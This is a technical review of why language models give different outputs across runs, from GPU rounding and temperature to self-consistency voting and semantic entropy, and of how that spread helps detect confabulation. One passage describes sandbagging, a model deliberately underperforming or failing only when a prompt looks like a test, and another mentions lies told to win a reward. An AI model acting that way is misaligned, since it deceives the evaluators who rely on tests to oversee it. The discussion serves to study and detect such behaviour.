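# Run-to-run variance in reasoning traces as a diagnostic for safety evaluation

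## Why does the same prompt produce different reasoning each time?

A large language model writes text one small piece at a time, and it often writes different text when given the same prompt twice. Sometimes only the phrasing differs, but the answer can change too, so benchmark scores move from one test to the next, and a model that refuses a dangerous request today may comply tomorrow. This variation is a nuisance for researchers who evaluate models for safety, but some of them have begun to use it as evidence, on the theory that the way a model's outputs vary can reveal why it produced them.

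Hiring offers a simple example. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, gave Qwen3-8B, a small model that reasons in writing before it answers, a short job description for a mid-level IT post and a candidate's résumé. The model had to decide, yes or no, whether the candidate should get an interview. The researchers ran each prompt in their set 100 times. On eight prompts the decision kept changing, and across those eight the model said yes in 46% of runs on average, though nothing about the job or the candidate had changed. (They went looking for such prompts, and picked this model because its answers varied, so the figure is no guide to how common near-even splits are.)

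A run is one complete generation from a given prompt under given settings. The text the model writes while working towards its answer is its reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Spread is how much repeated runs of the same prompt differ. A recruiter who ran the résumé prompt once would have received a firm decision and a trace full of reasons for it, with no hint that the next run might reach the opposite decision. Macar and colleagues conclude that a prompt defines a distribution over possible traces, and that a single trace drawn from it is an inadequate basis for explaining what the model does.

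### Sampling one token at a time

The draws happen at the level of tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, a formula turns the scores into probabilities, and a routine called the decoder picks one token and appends it to the text. Then the model scores the whole vocabulary again, with one more token to take into account. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, its probability is

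$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

where $T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how often the decoder picks a less probable token. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy case: a customer-service agent handling a refund has four possible next moves, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0.

| Temperature | Look up the order | Escalate the case | Ask for clarification | Deny the request |
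|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2.0 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

The scores are the same in every row. At temperature 1, the agent does something other than look up the order in more than a third of runs, and in about one run in fifty it denies the request outright. At temperature 0, the formula would divide by zero, so the software always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding.

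The randomness comes from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that turns a starting number, the seed, into a fixed sequence of random-looking numbers. With the same seed and the same probabilities, the model therefore produces the same text at any temperature. Evaluators of commercial models can seldom rely on this. *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) reports that most providers' interfaces either offer no control over the seed or fail to keep results stable when the infrastructure changes.

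Most individual token draws hardly matter, since a synonym leaves the argument unchanged. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) hypothesizes that a few tokens are different, and that replacing one of them with another probable token can change how the rest of the text turns out. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) gives an example from a school maths problem. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, began its solution with "There are 4 friends" followed by a comma, and then left the birthday host out of the count. When the researchers reduced the model's bias towards common tokens, a less common word replaced the comma, the solution included the host, and the answer was right. This change came from modifying the model rather than from resampling, but the better token already ranked second or third in the unmodified model, so ordinary sampling would presumably select it in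 some runs.

A reasoning trace can run to thousands of tokens, and each token depends on all the tokens before it, so an early difference changes the input to every later step. Under controlled conditions, a standard network performs the same calculation whenever it receives the same text. The variation arises outside the network, when the decoder samples a token. Two different traces are therefore not evidence that the model weighed two options, and Hydari and Iqbal warn against picturing the model as exploring several routes and settling on one.

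### Why runs differ even at temperature zero

Outputs can differ between runs even under greedy decoding, which removes random sampling. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from Thinking Machines Lab, describes a test in which the company's engineers gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, through the date of Feynman's birth. Then 992 placed the birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City".

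The reasoning varies because computers store numbers to a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of a sum affects its result. In the article's example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost to rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A language model computes its scores from very long sums. Graphics processors (GPUs) often split these sums into chunks, add up each chunk and combine the results. Splitting a sum differently slightly changes the last digits of the total.

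The scores a model computes for the same prompt can vary with the server's traffic. A server handles requests from several users together in a batch, the size of the batch changes with demand, and the software decides how to split its sums partly by that size. Another user's query arriving at the same moment can therefore slightly change the scores in an evaluator's test. A common explanation is that parallel processor cores race, and whichever finishes first adds its part first, but Thinking Machines Lab found that this doesn't happen when a model generates text. Repeating the same multiplication on the same GPU gives the same result to the last bit.

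Such a small numerical difference changes which token is chosen only when two tokens are almost tied. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) report an example in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*. In one answer, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another answer to the same question, from a different hardware configuration, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. They ran four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters under twelve combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, always with greedy decoding. For one reasoning model, more than 90% of the problems in a mathematics benchmark produced diverging texts when the software used the common 16-bit number format BF16. With 32-bit numbers, which round far more finely, the share fell to 2.2%, but the runs needed twice the memory and twice the time.

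Near-ties between the two leading tokens are rare at any one position, but a long text has more positions where one can occur. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between the two leading tokens at 2.6 million positions. At about 1% of them, the gap was small enough that a change of GPU could reverse the order. If each token has a probability $p$ of flipping, a text of $L$ tokens diverges somewhere with probability $1-(1-p)^L$. If $p$ is one in a thousand, for example, that probability is about 10% for a text of 100 tokens and over 99% for a trace of 5,000. Although the formula crudely treats every token alike, its predictions were typically within a factor of about 1.5 of the measured rates. Across three generations of GPU, the greedy text differed between at least one pair of machines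 for 31% to 100% of problems, depending on the model and the benchmark.

Engineers can fix the batch problem by keeping the order of additions in every sum the same regardless of batch size, a technique called batch-invariant inference. With it, the Feynman prompt produced 1,000 identical texts. The technique was slow at first. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, a workload that normally took 26 seconds took 55, or 42 after some tuning. Later the same month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of about 34% in SGLang, an open-source serving engine, and still recommended the feature mainly for debugging. The newest work has nearly eliminated the slowdown. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reported 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per token, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the built-in deterministic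 modes of two widely used engines.

The guarantee from Xin and colleagues' method, though, covers only one model on one hardware set-up with one fixed group of settings. *Vosti* (2026) points out that fixed arithmetic also doesn't help if the scheduler or the memory cache feeds it different input. Cooper and colleagues extended the idea across GPU generations for models of up to 8 billion parameters, and only one problem in one of their twelve tests still diverged. But fixed arithmetic can't prevent the variation that arises when a provider silently swaps in a new version of the model under the old name, a cause that *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) lists. When Potatmitis and colleagues lowered the temperature from 0.7 to zero in their benchmark runs, scores varied about as much as before, and they could not isolate the reason.

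A perfectly deterministic server would not help an evaluator, because it would return the same decision on the résumé prompt every time and hide the near-even split between yes and no. Evaluators who want to study this variation need to sample above temperature zero with different seeds. Yuan and colleagues caution that some of the variation they measure will come from rounding rather than the model's own uncertainty.

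### What differs, and what has to stay the same

Two runs can differ in their wording, their reasoning, or their final answer or decision, and large variation in one need not mean large variation in another. Xin and colleagues gave two models 1,319 grade-school maths problems at temperature zero under three levels of server load. One model's text changed on 790 problems and its answer on only 33, while the other's text changed on 484 and its answer on 16. Both models get about 94% of these problems right, which leaves little room for their answers to vary, so the results could well differ on harder questions.

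Two runs can also produce nearly identical text but different results. In an example from Hydari and Iqbal, an agent writes a database query that in one run selects customers whose status is "active", and in another selects those whose status is "active" or "pending".

Reasoning can vary between runs even when the decision stays the same. Macar and colleagues found that the résumé model was more likely to reject a candidate after remarking that the candidate was overqualified, and often also after mentioning skills irrelevant to the job. One run could therefore reject a candidate for being overqualified, while another rejected the same candidate for having irrelevant skills. An evaluator who compared only the decisions would count the two runs as identical.

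Rerunning a prompt also differs from rewording it. Potatmitis and colleagues, who ran every configuration 30 times, explain that rewording tests whether the reasoning survives a change in the input, while rerunning measures the variation that remains when the input is fixed. The résumé study did both. It presented each résumé under four names, chosen to suggest a Black or white man or woman. A difference between the names would point to bias, while flips across reruns under a single name are run-to-run variation.

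A prompt can easily change by accident. The standard template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date, and Cooper and colleagues found that tests that ran past midnight were comparing different prompts. That alone produced apparent divergence of up to 37.6% between GPUs when the true divergence was zero.

### What the spread might mean

If an evaluator runs one prompt fifty times and gets several different answers, the model may be confabulating. A confabulating model lacks the relevant knowledge and produces arbitrary wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the seed. If asked for the birthday of an obscure official, it should give dates scattered across the calendar.

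Alternatively, the model may be able to do the task, but not reliably, so it answers correctly in some runs and makes errors in the rest. A single run would then make the model look either able or unable, depending on luck.

Strategic behaviour, in which the output serves some end other than answering well, should produce a different pattern again. For example, a model that sandbags, meaning it deliberately performs below its ability on a test, might fail consistently across runs, or fail only when the prompt looks like a test. Rerunning the same prompt can reveal consistent failure, but evaluators have to change the prompt to find out whether the failure depends on its looking like a test.

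These are naive predictions, and each has exceptions. For instance, a model can repeat the same false answer in every run without a strategic reason. The evidence that variation between runs helps identify the cause is strongest for confabulation and weakest for strategic behaviour.

Runs can also differ because the question has more than one reasonable answer. If a user asks who won the cup in 2018 without naming the sport, a model that knows every cup winner may still give several answers. This could also explain the variation on the résumé prompts, because yes and no may both be reasonable for a borderline candidate.

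Research on these questions uses two main measures. Entropy, $H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$, measures how evenly runs are spread across answers, where $p_i$ is the share of runs that gave answer $i$. Ten runs that all agree have an entropy of 0 bits, an even split between two answers has 1 bit, and ten different answers have about 3.3 bits. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a detector of wrong answers scores a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

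## How is the spread of sampled answers measured?

The simplest measure of spread began as a way to get better answers. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) proposed sampling several reasoning traces for the same question, discarding the reasoning and keeping the most common final answer. One of its test questions asks for the distance between two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. Under greedy decoding, Google's PaLM model subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two sampled traces reached the right answer, 25, in different ways. One subtracted 20 and 15 from 60, and the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20 from that.

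The procedure, self-consistency, has three steps:

1. Prompt the model to reason before it answers, and sample $m$ traces at a temperature above zero.
2. Extract the final answer $a_i$ from each trace, for example the number after the words "The answer is".
3. Return the answer with the most votes:

$$\hat a=\arg\max_a\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb{1}(a_i=a)$$

where $\mathbb{1}(a_i=a)$ is 1 if trace $i$ ends in answer $a$ and 0 if it doesn't. The winner needs only more votes than any other answer, not more than half.

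With 40 traces per question, PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, rose from 56.5% to 74.4%. Five or ten traces usually gave most of the gain. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability PaLM assigned to its trace, adjusted for length, and got 74.1%. PaLM assigned about the same probability to its wrong solutions as to its right ones, so the weights were nearly equal and made little difference. Agreement between runs therefore gave information about correctness that the probability of a single run did not.

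### When voting helps and when it hurts

Wang and colleagues hypothesized that correct reasoning, however varied, tends to reach the same answer, while mistaken reasoning reaches different ones. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 40% of runs, and the other 60% is spread evenly over six wrong answers. A vote over many runs is then almost always right, because each wrong answer gets only about 10% of the votes. If the whole 60% instead falls on one wrong answer, voting is less accurate than a single run. A vote over five runs is right 32% of the time, and a vote over 41 runs about 10%.

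*Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that as the number of runs grows, the probability that the right answer gets more votes than a particular wrong one goes to 1 if the right answer is more likely in a single run, and to 0 if it is less likely. More sampling therefore makes the vote more certain to return the model's most likely answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

In practice, separate runs do make the same errors. In *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026), a majority vote over three runs of Google's Gemini scored 77.38 on a test about video clips, compared with 78.54 for a single call. The gap is small, and it arose because two or more of the three runs shared the same misreading, such as counting one object twice because it appears in two shots. The effect is larger on questions that a model usually gets wrong. *Decomposing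 Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) looked at 37 graduate-level science questions on which single runs of gpt-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, were right about 13% of the time. Voting lowered that accuracy by 9 percentage points. It still raised the average over the whole benchmark because easier questions outnumbered these, so an overall score can hide the loss.

Voting can also fail when errors scatter, if the sample is small. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026) took five samples per question from small models. One of them, a version of Qwen, gave an average of 3.8 different answers per question, so two matching wrong answers were often enough to win. In 80–90% of the cases where voting did harm, the winning answer had at most two votes. Some of those losses are presumably bad luck that more sampling would correct, whereas a shared misreading becomes more likely to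 win with more runs.

The recommendations in this literature conflict. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) found that gains from voting level off early on modern models and sometimes reverse, and it recommends saving the method for difficult problems. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that on hard science problems, voting made small models worse on most of the questions. Difficulty is probably the wrong guide to when voting helps. Voting helps little on a problem that a model solves in 95% of runs, and a lot on one that it solves in 40% of runs with scattered errors. If the model solves the problem in 13% of runs and its errors agree, voting lowers accuracy. An evaluator who doesn't know the right answer can't easily tell the last two cases apart.

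### Vote share as a confidence score

The vote also gives the share of runs that agree with the winning answer. On GSM8K, Wang and colleagues found that this share correlated with accuracy, and they suggested treating a low share as a sign that the model is uncertain of the answer. An evaluator can trust an answer of 25 more if nine runs in ten give it than if four in ten do.

Later results give weaker support for treating agreement as a sign of correctness. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* examined the 20% of runs with the highest agreement and judged high agreement "informative but far from reliable". *When Self-Consistency Backfires* reports that agreement did not reveal when the vote was safe on its hard problems. Agreement can mislead because a model that gives the same wrong answer every time gets a perfect vote share.

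To compute vote share, a program must also tell whether two answers are the same. This is easy for numbers and multiple-choice letters but much harder for prose.

### Text with no single answer

A biography has no final answer to count. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, got round this by scoring a passage one sentence at a time. They had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about individual people, and labelled all 1,908 sentences by hand. Only 27% were accurate. Their method, which needs nothing but the model's text, works as follows:

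1. Generate the passage to be checked, at temperature zero.
2. Generate $N=20$ more passages from the same prompt, at temperature 1.
3. Compare each sentence of the original with each of the 20 samples, and average the results.

In the most accurate variant, a second language model reads one sample and answers yes or no to whether it supports the sentence. Yes counts as 0, no as 1 and anything else as 0.5, so the score for sentence $i$ is

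$$S(i)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}x_i^n$$

where $x_i^n$ is the result for sample $n$. A score near 1 means that the other runs did not repeat the claim, which suggests that the model made it up.

Manakul and colleagues tried four other ways to make the comparison. One used a natural language inference (NLI) model, a small classifier that predicts whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Another found the word in each sentence that was rarest across the samples. A third measured how similar the sentences were, and the fourth generated multiple-choice questions about the passage to check whether the samples led to the same answers. When the sentence scores were averaged over each passage, the yes-or-no variant had a correlation of 0.78 with the human labels, the NLI variant 0.74 and the rare-word variant 0.65.

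The yes-or-no variant calls a language model once per sentence for each sample, so checking an average passage of eight sentences against 20 samples takes 160 calls. With four samples the correlation was still 0.76, but the researchers considered the NLI variant the most practical compromise.

Comparing whole sentences with whole passages has two weaknesses. A sentence can contain both a true fact and a false one, as Manakul and colleagues acknowledge. Two biographies of the same person may also cover different things. If a sample never mentions where the subject went to school, it does not support a sentence about the school, so the yes-or-no variant should treat the omission the same as a contradiction.

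### Semantic entropy, step by step

Semantic entropy, which a group at Oxford introduced in 2023, measures the spread of meanings rather than of wordings. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" mean the same thing, but a measure that compares strings would count them as maximum disagreement. Comparing strings can also understate disagreement. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, sometimes gave the right answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one that differs by one letter, KRAS G12D.

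Their method for short answers runs like this:

1. Sample about ten answers to the question at temperature 1. Generate one more at temperature 0.1, which serves as the model's best answer and is the one under test.
2. Take the sampled answers one at a time. Compare each with the first member of every existing group, and add it to a group if each of the two answers entails the other, meaning that if either is true the other must be. If no group fits, start a new one.
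3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group.
4. Compute the entropy of the group probabilities.

The comparison in step 2 takes the question into account. "Paris" entails nothing on its own, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it means the same as "The capital of France is Paris." Farquhar and colleagues tested both a small NLI model and general-purpose language models for judging entailment, and chose GPT-3.5 for sentence-length answers because its judgments agreed well with people's.

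If $x$ is the question, $s$ an answer and $c$ a group of answers with the same meaning, then

$$P(c\mid x)=\sum_{s\in c}P(s\mid x),\qquad \mathrm{SE}(x)=-\sum_{c}P(c\mid x)\,\ln P(c\mid x)$$

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which shrinks as the answer gets longer. The researchers replace the product with the geometric mean of the token probabilities so that long answers don't distort the result. They say this correction works in practice but has little theoretical justification. Since ten samples can't cover every possible answer, they also rescale the group probabilities to add up to 1.

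Many commercial models don't provide token probabilities, but the discrete version of semantic entropy needs only text. It calculates the probability of a group by dividing the number of answers in it by the number of samples. Farquhar and colleagues found that the discrete version performed about as well as the full version.

Say a model answers a question ten times, and six answers give one meaning, three give another and one gives a third. The discrete semantic entropy is

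$$-(0.6\ln 0.6+0.3\ln 0.3+0.1\ln 0.1)\approx 0.90$$

Entropy is in nats because the logarithm is natural; one nat is about 1.44 bits. If the four minority answers had all differed from each other, the entropy would be 1.23 nats, but the vote share would still be 0.6.

| How ten answers group | Vote share | Semantic entropy (nats) | Entropy divided by ln 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten agree | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
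| 5/5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| 6/3/1 | 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| 6/1/1/1/1 | 0.6 | 1.23 | 0.53 |
| All ten differ | 0.1 | 2.30 | 1.00 |

Vote share depends only on the largest group, while entropy depends on all of them, so the two can rank prompts in opposite orders. The 5/5 split has a lower vote share than 6/3/1, which suggests less confidence, but also a lower entropy, which suggests more. Scattered errors raise the entropy but make the winner more secure, since an answer with six votes has a safer lead over four rivals with one vote each than over a single rival with three. The margin between the top answers is therefore more useful for judging whether further runs would change the winner, and the number of different answers is more useful for checking whether the model is fabricating them. For a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to interview a job candidate, the choice of measure hardly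 matters, because with only two possible answers the vote share determines the entropy.

The last column of the table shows a common adjustment. To compare tests with different numbers of samples, *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) divides the entropy by the logarithm of the number of samples, which puts every result between 0 and 1. The results still aren't fully comparable. A model that splits evenly between two answers scores 0.5 with four samples and 0.25 with sixteen, though its behaviour is the same.

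### How grouping goes wrong

The measured entropy depends on how the answers are grouped, and sensible rules can group them badly. Farquhar and colleagues give an example from Llama 2, an open model from Meta. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, the model answered "1 October 1998" in some runs and "1998" in others. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the two-way test put them in separate groups, and the method flagged a correct answer as a probable confabulation. The researchers print three of the sampled answers, two with the full date and one with the year. The entropy of these three is 0.64 nats, but it would be zero if the test had grouped them together.

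The grouping can also treat different answers as the same. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a blog post that accompanied the paper, the Oxford group OATML gives the example of a question about which part of the body encephalitis inflames. The system grouped "brain" with "central nervous system", although only the first is right in that context. Such an error hides a real disagreement. OATML strongly recommends inspecting actual groupings before using the method for a new purpose.

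For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues use a looser test that groups two answers if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. This test would fix the BSkyB case by merging the date with the year. But it would presumably also merge "brain" with "central nervous system", since an inflammation of the brain is an inflammation of the central nervous system. How much detail matters depends on the question, so no fixed rule can settle it.

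The order of the answers can also affect the entropy if each new answer is compared only with the first member of each group. This happens when the judge's decisions don't carry over from one pair to the next. For example, an imperfect judge may accept A as equivalent to B, and B to C, but reject A and C. If B comes first, all three answers land in one group and the entropy is zero. If A comes first, C forms its own group and the entropy is 0.64 nats. Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, avoid the problem by scoring the similarity of every pair of answers and letting an answer belong partly to several groups. They report more stable estimates, particularly when samples are few or the judgements noisy. Their method requires choosing several extra settings, including how sharply to separate the groups. *When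 Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) lists other variants that replace strict groups with degrees of similarity.

### Long passages

Applying semantic entropy to a biography raises the difficulty that SelfCheckGPT ran into. When Farquhar and colleagues considered regenerating each sentence of a passage, they found that a model might write about the person's family in one run and profession in the next. That variation reflects uncertainty about what to mention rather than about the facts. Their solution is to turn each claim into questions:

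1. A language model splits the passage into separate factual claims.
2. For each claim, a language model writes six questions to which the claim could be the answer.
3. The original model answers each question three times.
4. For each question, compute the semantic entropy of the three new answers together with the original claim.
5. Average the six entropies to get a score for the claim.

They tested this on biographies that GPT-4 had written of 21 people who were notable enough for a Wikipedia page but not much discussed elsewhere. The biographies contained 150 claims, of which 45 were false. Each claim needs 18 new answers, so an average biography with seven claims needs about 130, plus the calls that split the text and write the questions. Writing the questions was the main source of errors, since some missed the point of the claim. GPT-4 also often declined to answer, which the researchers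 had rarely seen in smaller models. Consistent answers of "unknown" would normally give very low entropy, which would be misread as certainty, so they set the entropy to its maximum if more than half of the answers to a question contained a word such as "unknown" or "unclear".

### Cheaper estimates

OATML estimates that semantic entropy takes about ten times as much computation as answering the question once. Most of that goes to generating the extra answers, but comparing them also adds computation. Ten answers need nine comparisons if they all agree and 45 if they all differ, with each comparison made in both directions. OATML advises that about five samples are enough, although its own experiments used ten.

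With very few samples, the discrete estimate is crude. Two answers either agree, which gives an entropy of 0, or differ, which gives 0.69, and nothing in between is possible. Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, start instead from a prior belief about how a model's answers might be distributed over meanings and update it with each sample. If there are $K$ possible meanings and $c_j$ of the $N$ samples had meaning $j$, the expected entropy $h$ is

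$$\mathbb{E}[h]=\psi(1+K\alpha+N)-\sum_{j=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha+c_j}{K\alpha+N}\,\psi(\alpha+c_j+1)$$

where $\psi$ is the digamma function, a standard function that behaves roughly like a logarithm, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the prior belief. With three possible meanings and $\alpha=1$, for instance, the expected entropy is 0.83 nats before any sampling, 0.78 after two answers that agree and 0.47 after ten that agree. The discrete estimate would be zero after two answers and zero after ten, as if two agreeing runs were as convincing as ten.

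The researchers then add the probabilities of the sampled texts, which they call key to good results. A meaning must be at least as probable as the sampled texts that express it, taken together. If a single sampled answer had a probability of 0.95, the entropy over three meanings could not exceed 0.23 nats, so one run would be enough to show that the entropy is low. The method can therefore work with one sample, even though there is no other answer to compare it with. Since the number of possible meanings is unknown, the method estimates typical numbers from 200 training prompts. It keeps sampling until the entropy estimate is precise enough, so prompts with less certain estimates get more runs.

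On average, this approach matched the detection performance of ordinary semantic entropy with 41% fewer generations. Most of the advantage comes at small sample sizes. For Llama 2 on trivia questions, the AUROC was 0.74 with two samples, against 0.67 for the discrete version, and 0.76 against 0.73 with five. The method needs token probabilities, which rules out some commercial models. For a newer Mistral model with two samples per prompt, the probability of a single answer was a better predictor than this method on one of the four datasets.

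*Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) removes the need to sample repeatedly once training is over. It trains a probe, a simple linear classifier, to predict from one run whether semantic entropy is high or low. The probe's input is the model's hidden state, the long list of numbers that each layer of the network produces for every token. To create the training labels, the researchers sampled ten answers to each of many questions and computed the semantic entropy. Training does not require correct answers to the questions.

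The probes predicted high or low semantic entropy with an AUROC of 0.7 to 0.95, depending on the model and the dataset. They did nearly as well when they read the hidden state at the last token of the question, before the model had generated anything. So before the first random draw, the network's internal state already contains information about how much its answers will vary. Some of that information may be about the question rather than the model's knowledge. One dataset contained many yes-or-no questions, which allow few different answers, and Kossen and colleagues suspect that recognising such questions was enough for a high score there. More convincingly, when the researchers added a passage containing the answer to each trivia question, the average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50, and the probe's predictions fell too, though it had never seen such passages in training.

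The probes detected wrong answers less well than actual sampling, which took ten times as much compute. But on unfamiliar kinds of question, they beat probes trained directly on right and wrong answers by 2 to 10 points of AUROC, depending on the model. An outside evaluator usually can't use them, because they require access to the network's internals.

### What researchers use on reasoning models

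For models that write long traces, recent work mostly returns to counting final answers. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) uses the majority vote as its baseline in tests of three open reasoning models on competition mathematics. *Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty* (2026) uses the plain entropy of the extracted answers as a baseline, and *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* computes semantic entropy over the letters of multiple-choice options. When answers are this short, grouping them by meaning is trivial, so semantic entropy is the same as the ordinary entropy of the vote.

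He, Liu and Sanchez (2026), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Reasoning under Limited Supervision*, use the same quantity to select trustworthy traces. They sample several traces for a question whose answer they don't know, compute the entropy of the final answers, divide by the logarithm of the number of traces, and keep a trace only if the result is below a threshold. On four sets of maths problems, 91% to 100% of the answers they kept were right. The 100% is weak evidence for the filter, because it comes from a dataset on which every method they compared scored 100%. Low entropy is also evidence only for the answer, since a trace can reach a correct result through invalid steps.

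Counting final answers may not be the best way to use reasoning traces, which take a lot of compute to generate. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026), a vote-based measure improved with more samples but consistently performed worse than the confidence that the models stated in words. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) criticizes self-consistency for needing 10 to 40 samples per question and discarding the information in the individual steps. No measure of spread within one model can catch an error that the model repeats in every run, so Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, also compare the model's answers with those of other models.

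## How well does disagreement between runs expose confabulation?

Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 what the protein STARD10 does. Three runs gave three different answers: that it affects the cell's internal skeleton, that it regulates the reshuffling of DNA when egg and sperm cells form, and that it promotes the breakdown of fat in the liver. The answer under test gave a fourth function. None of the four matched the reference answer, which is that STARD10 carries lipids. Semantic entropy was high, so the method correctly predicted a confabulation.

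The evaluation covered six open models of the time, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and five sets of questions: trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and maths word problems. Each model's answer to each question was sampled ten times. Across the 30 combinations of model and question set, entropy computed on the meaning of the answers had an average AUROC of 0.790, where guessing would give 0.5. Entropy computed on their wording averaged 0.691. P(True), a method that shows the model its answer beside some brainstormed alternatives and reads off the probability that the next token is "True", averaged 0.698. A classifier trained on the models' hidden states averaged 0.687, and it did worse on kinds of question missing from its training data.

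Semantic entropy scored between 0.78 and 0.81 for every model family and size, whereas P(True) seemed to improve as models grew. The models tested are long out of date, but semantic entropy still does fairly well in newer comparisons. In *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), it scored 0.81 on one dataset and 0.74 on another, slightly behind a related measure called semantic density.

These scores cover all wrong answers, but Farquhar and colleagues did not intend semantic entropy to catch misconceptions learned from bad training data, lies told in pursuit of a reward, or systematic failures of reasoning. They therefore regard their results as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulation itself. In the University of Oxford's *Major research into ‘hallucinating’ generative models advances reliability of artificial intelligence*, Farquhar said, "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes,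 this new method won't catch that." Farquhar also described confident, systematic failures as the most dangerous kind.

### Errors that a model repeats in every run

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sorted wrong answers by whether they varied and scored the detectors on each kind. For each question, they took a model's greedy answer and sampled 15 more at a temperature of 0.5. They called a wrong greedy answer a self-consistent error if all 16 answers meant the same thing, and an inconsistent error otherwise. The table gives the range of AUROCs across four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and two question sets, one on science and one on trivia.

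| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probabilities of the answer | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Classifier on the model's hidden state | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same, plus a second model's hidden state | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy's collapse follows largely from the definition. An error that comes back with the same meaning in every run has an entropy of zero, and no right answer can have less. At best the two tie, so the AUROC is half the share of right answers that also have zero entropy. If a quarter of the right answers vary a little, for example, the AUROC is 0.375, which is worse than guessing. (Two of the eight scores came out slightly above 0.5, presumably because the detector drew fresh samples.)

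The other detectors also did worse on self-consistent errors. Even the classifier that reads the model's hidden state scored 0.06 to 0.14 lower. These results are better evidence that such errors are hard to spot, because these detectors don't compare runs.

In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan, A and colleagues (2026) set out to measure how much of the difference is circular. They asked four models each question three times and kept the questions that all three runs got wrong. They counted an error as repeated if at least two of the three answers agreed, and as varying otherwise. In one repeated error, a model answered baseball all three times when asked which sport Masahito Noto plays, though the correct answer is football. In one varying error, the answers for the composer of "The Mission" were "various", James Horner and The Doors, though the correct answer is Ennio Morricone. Disagreement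 between answers had an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.96 on varying errors and 0.34 to 0.55 on repeated ones.

They did not treat that gap as independent evidence, because the statistic used to sort the errors was almost perfectly correlated with the one used to detect them. They kept the sorting fixed and tried detecting errors with other measures, such as how many words the full responses shared. The gap shrank from 0.35–0.46 to 0.08–0.29 but remained in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. These measures still compare the same three responses, so some circularity may remain. The strictest test used two diffusion models, which write by filling in masked text over many steps, and looked only at how a single run settled on its answer. Repeated errors were again harder to detect, clearly in one model and less clearly in the other. But the AUROC on them rose to between 0.60 and 0.79, so this method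 could detect them to some extent.

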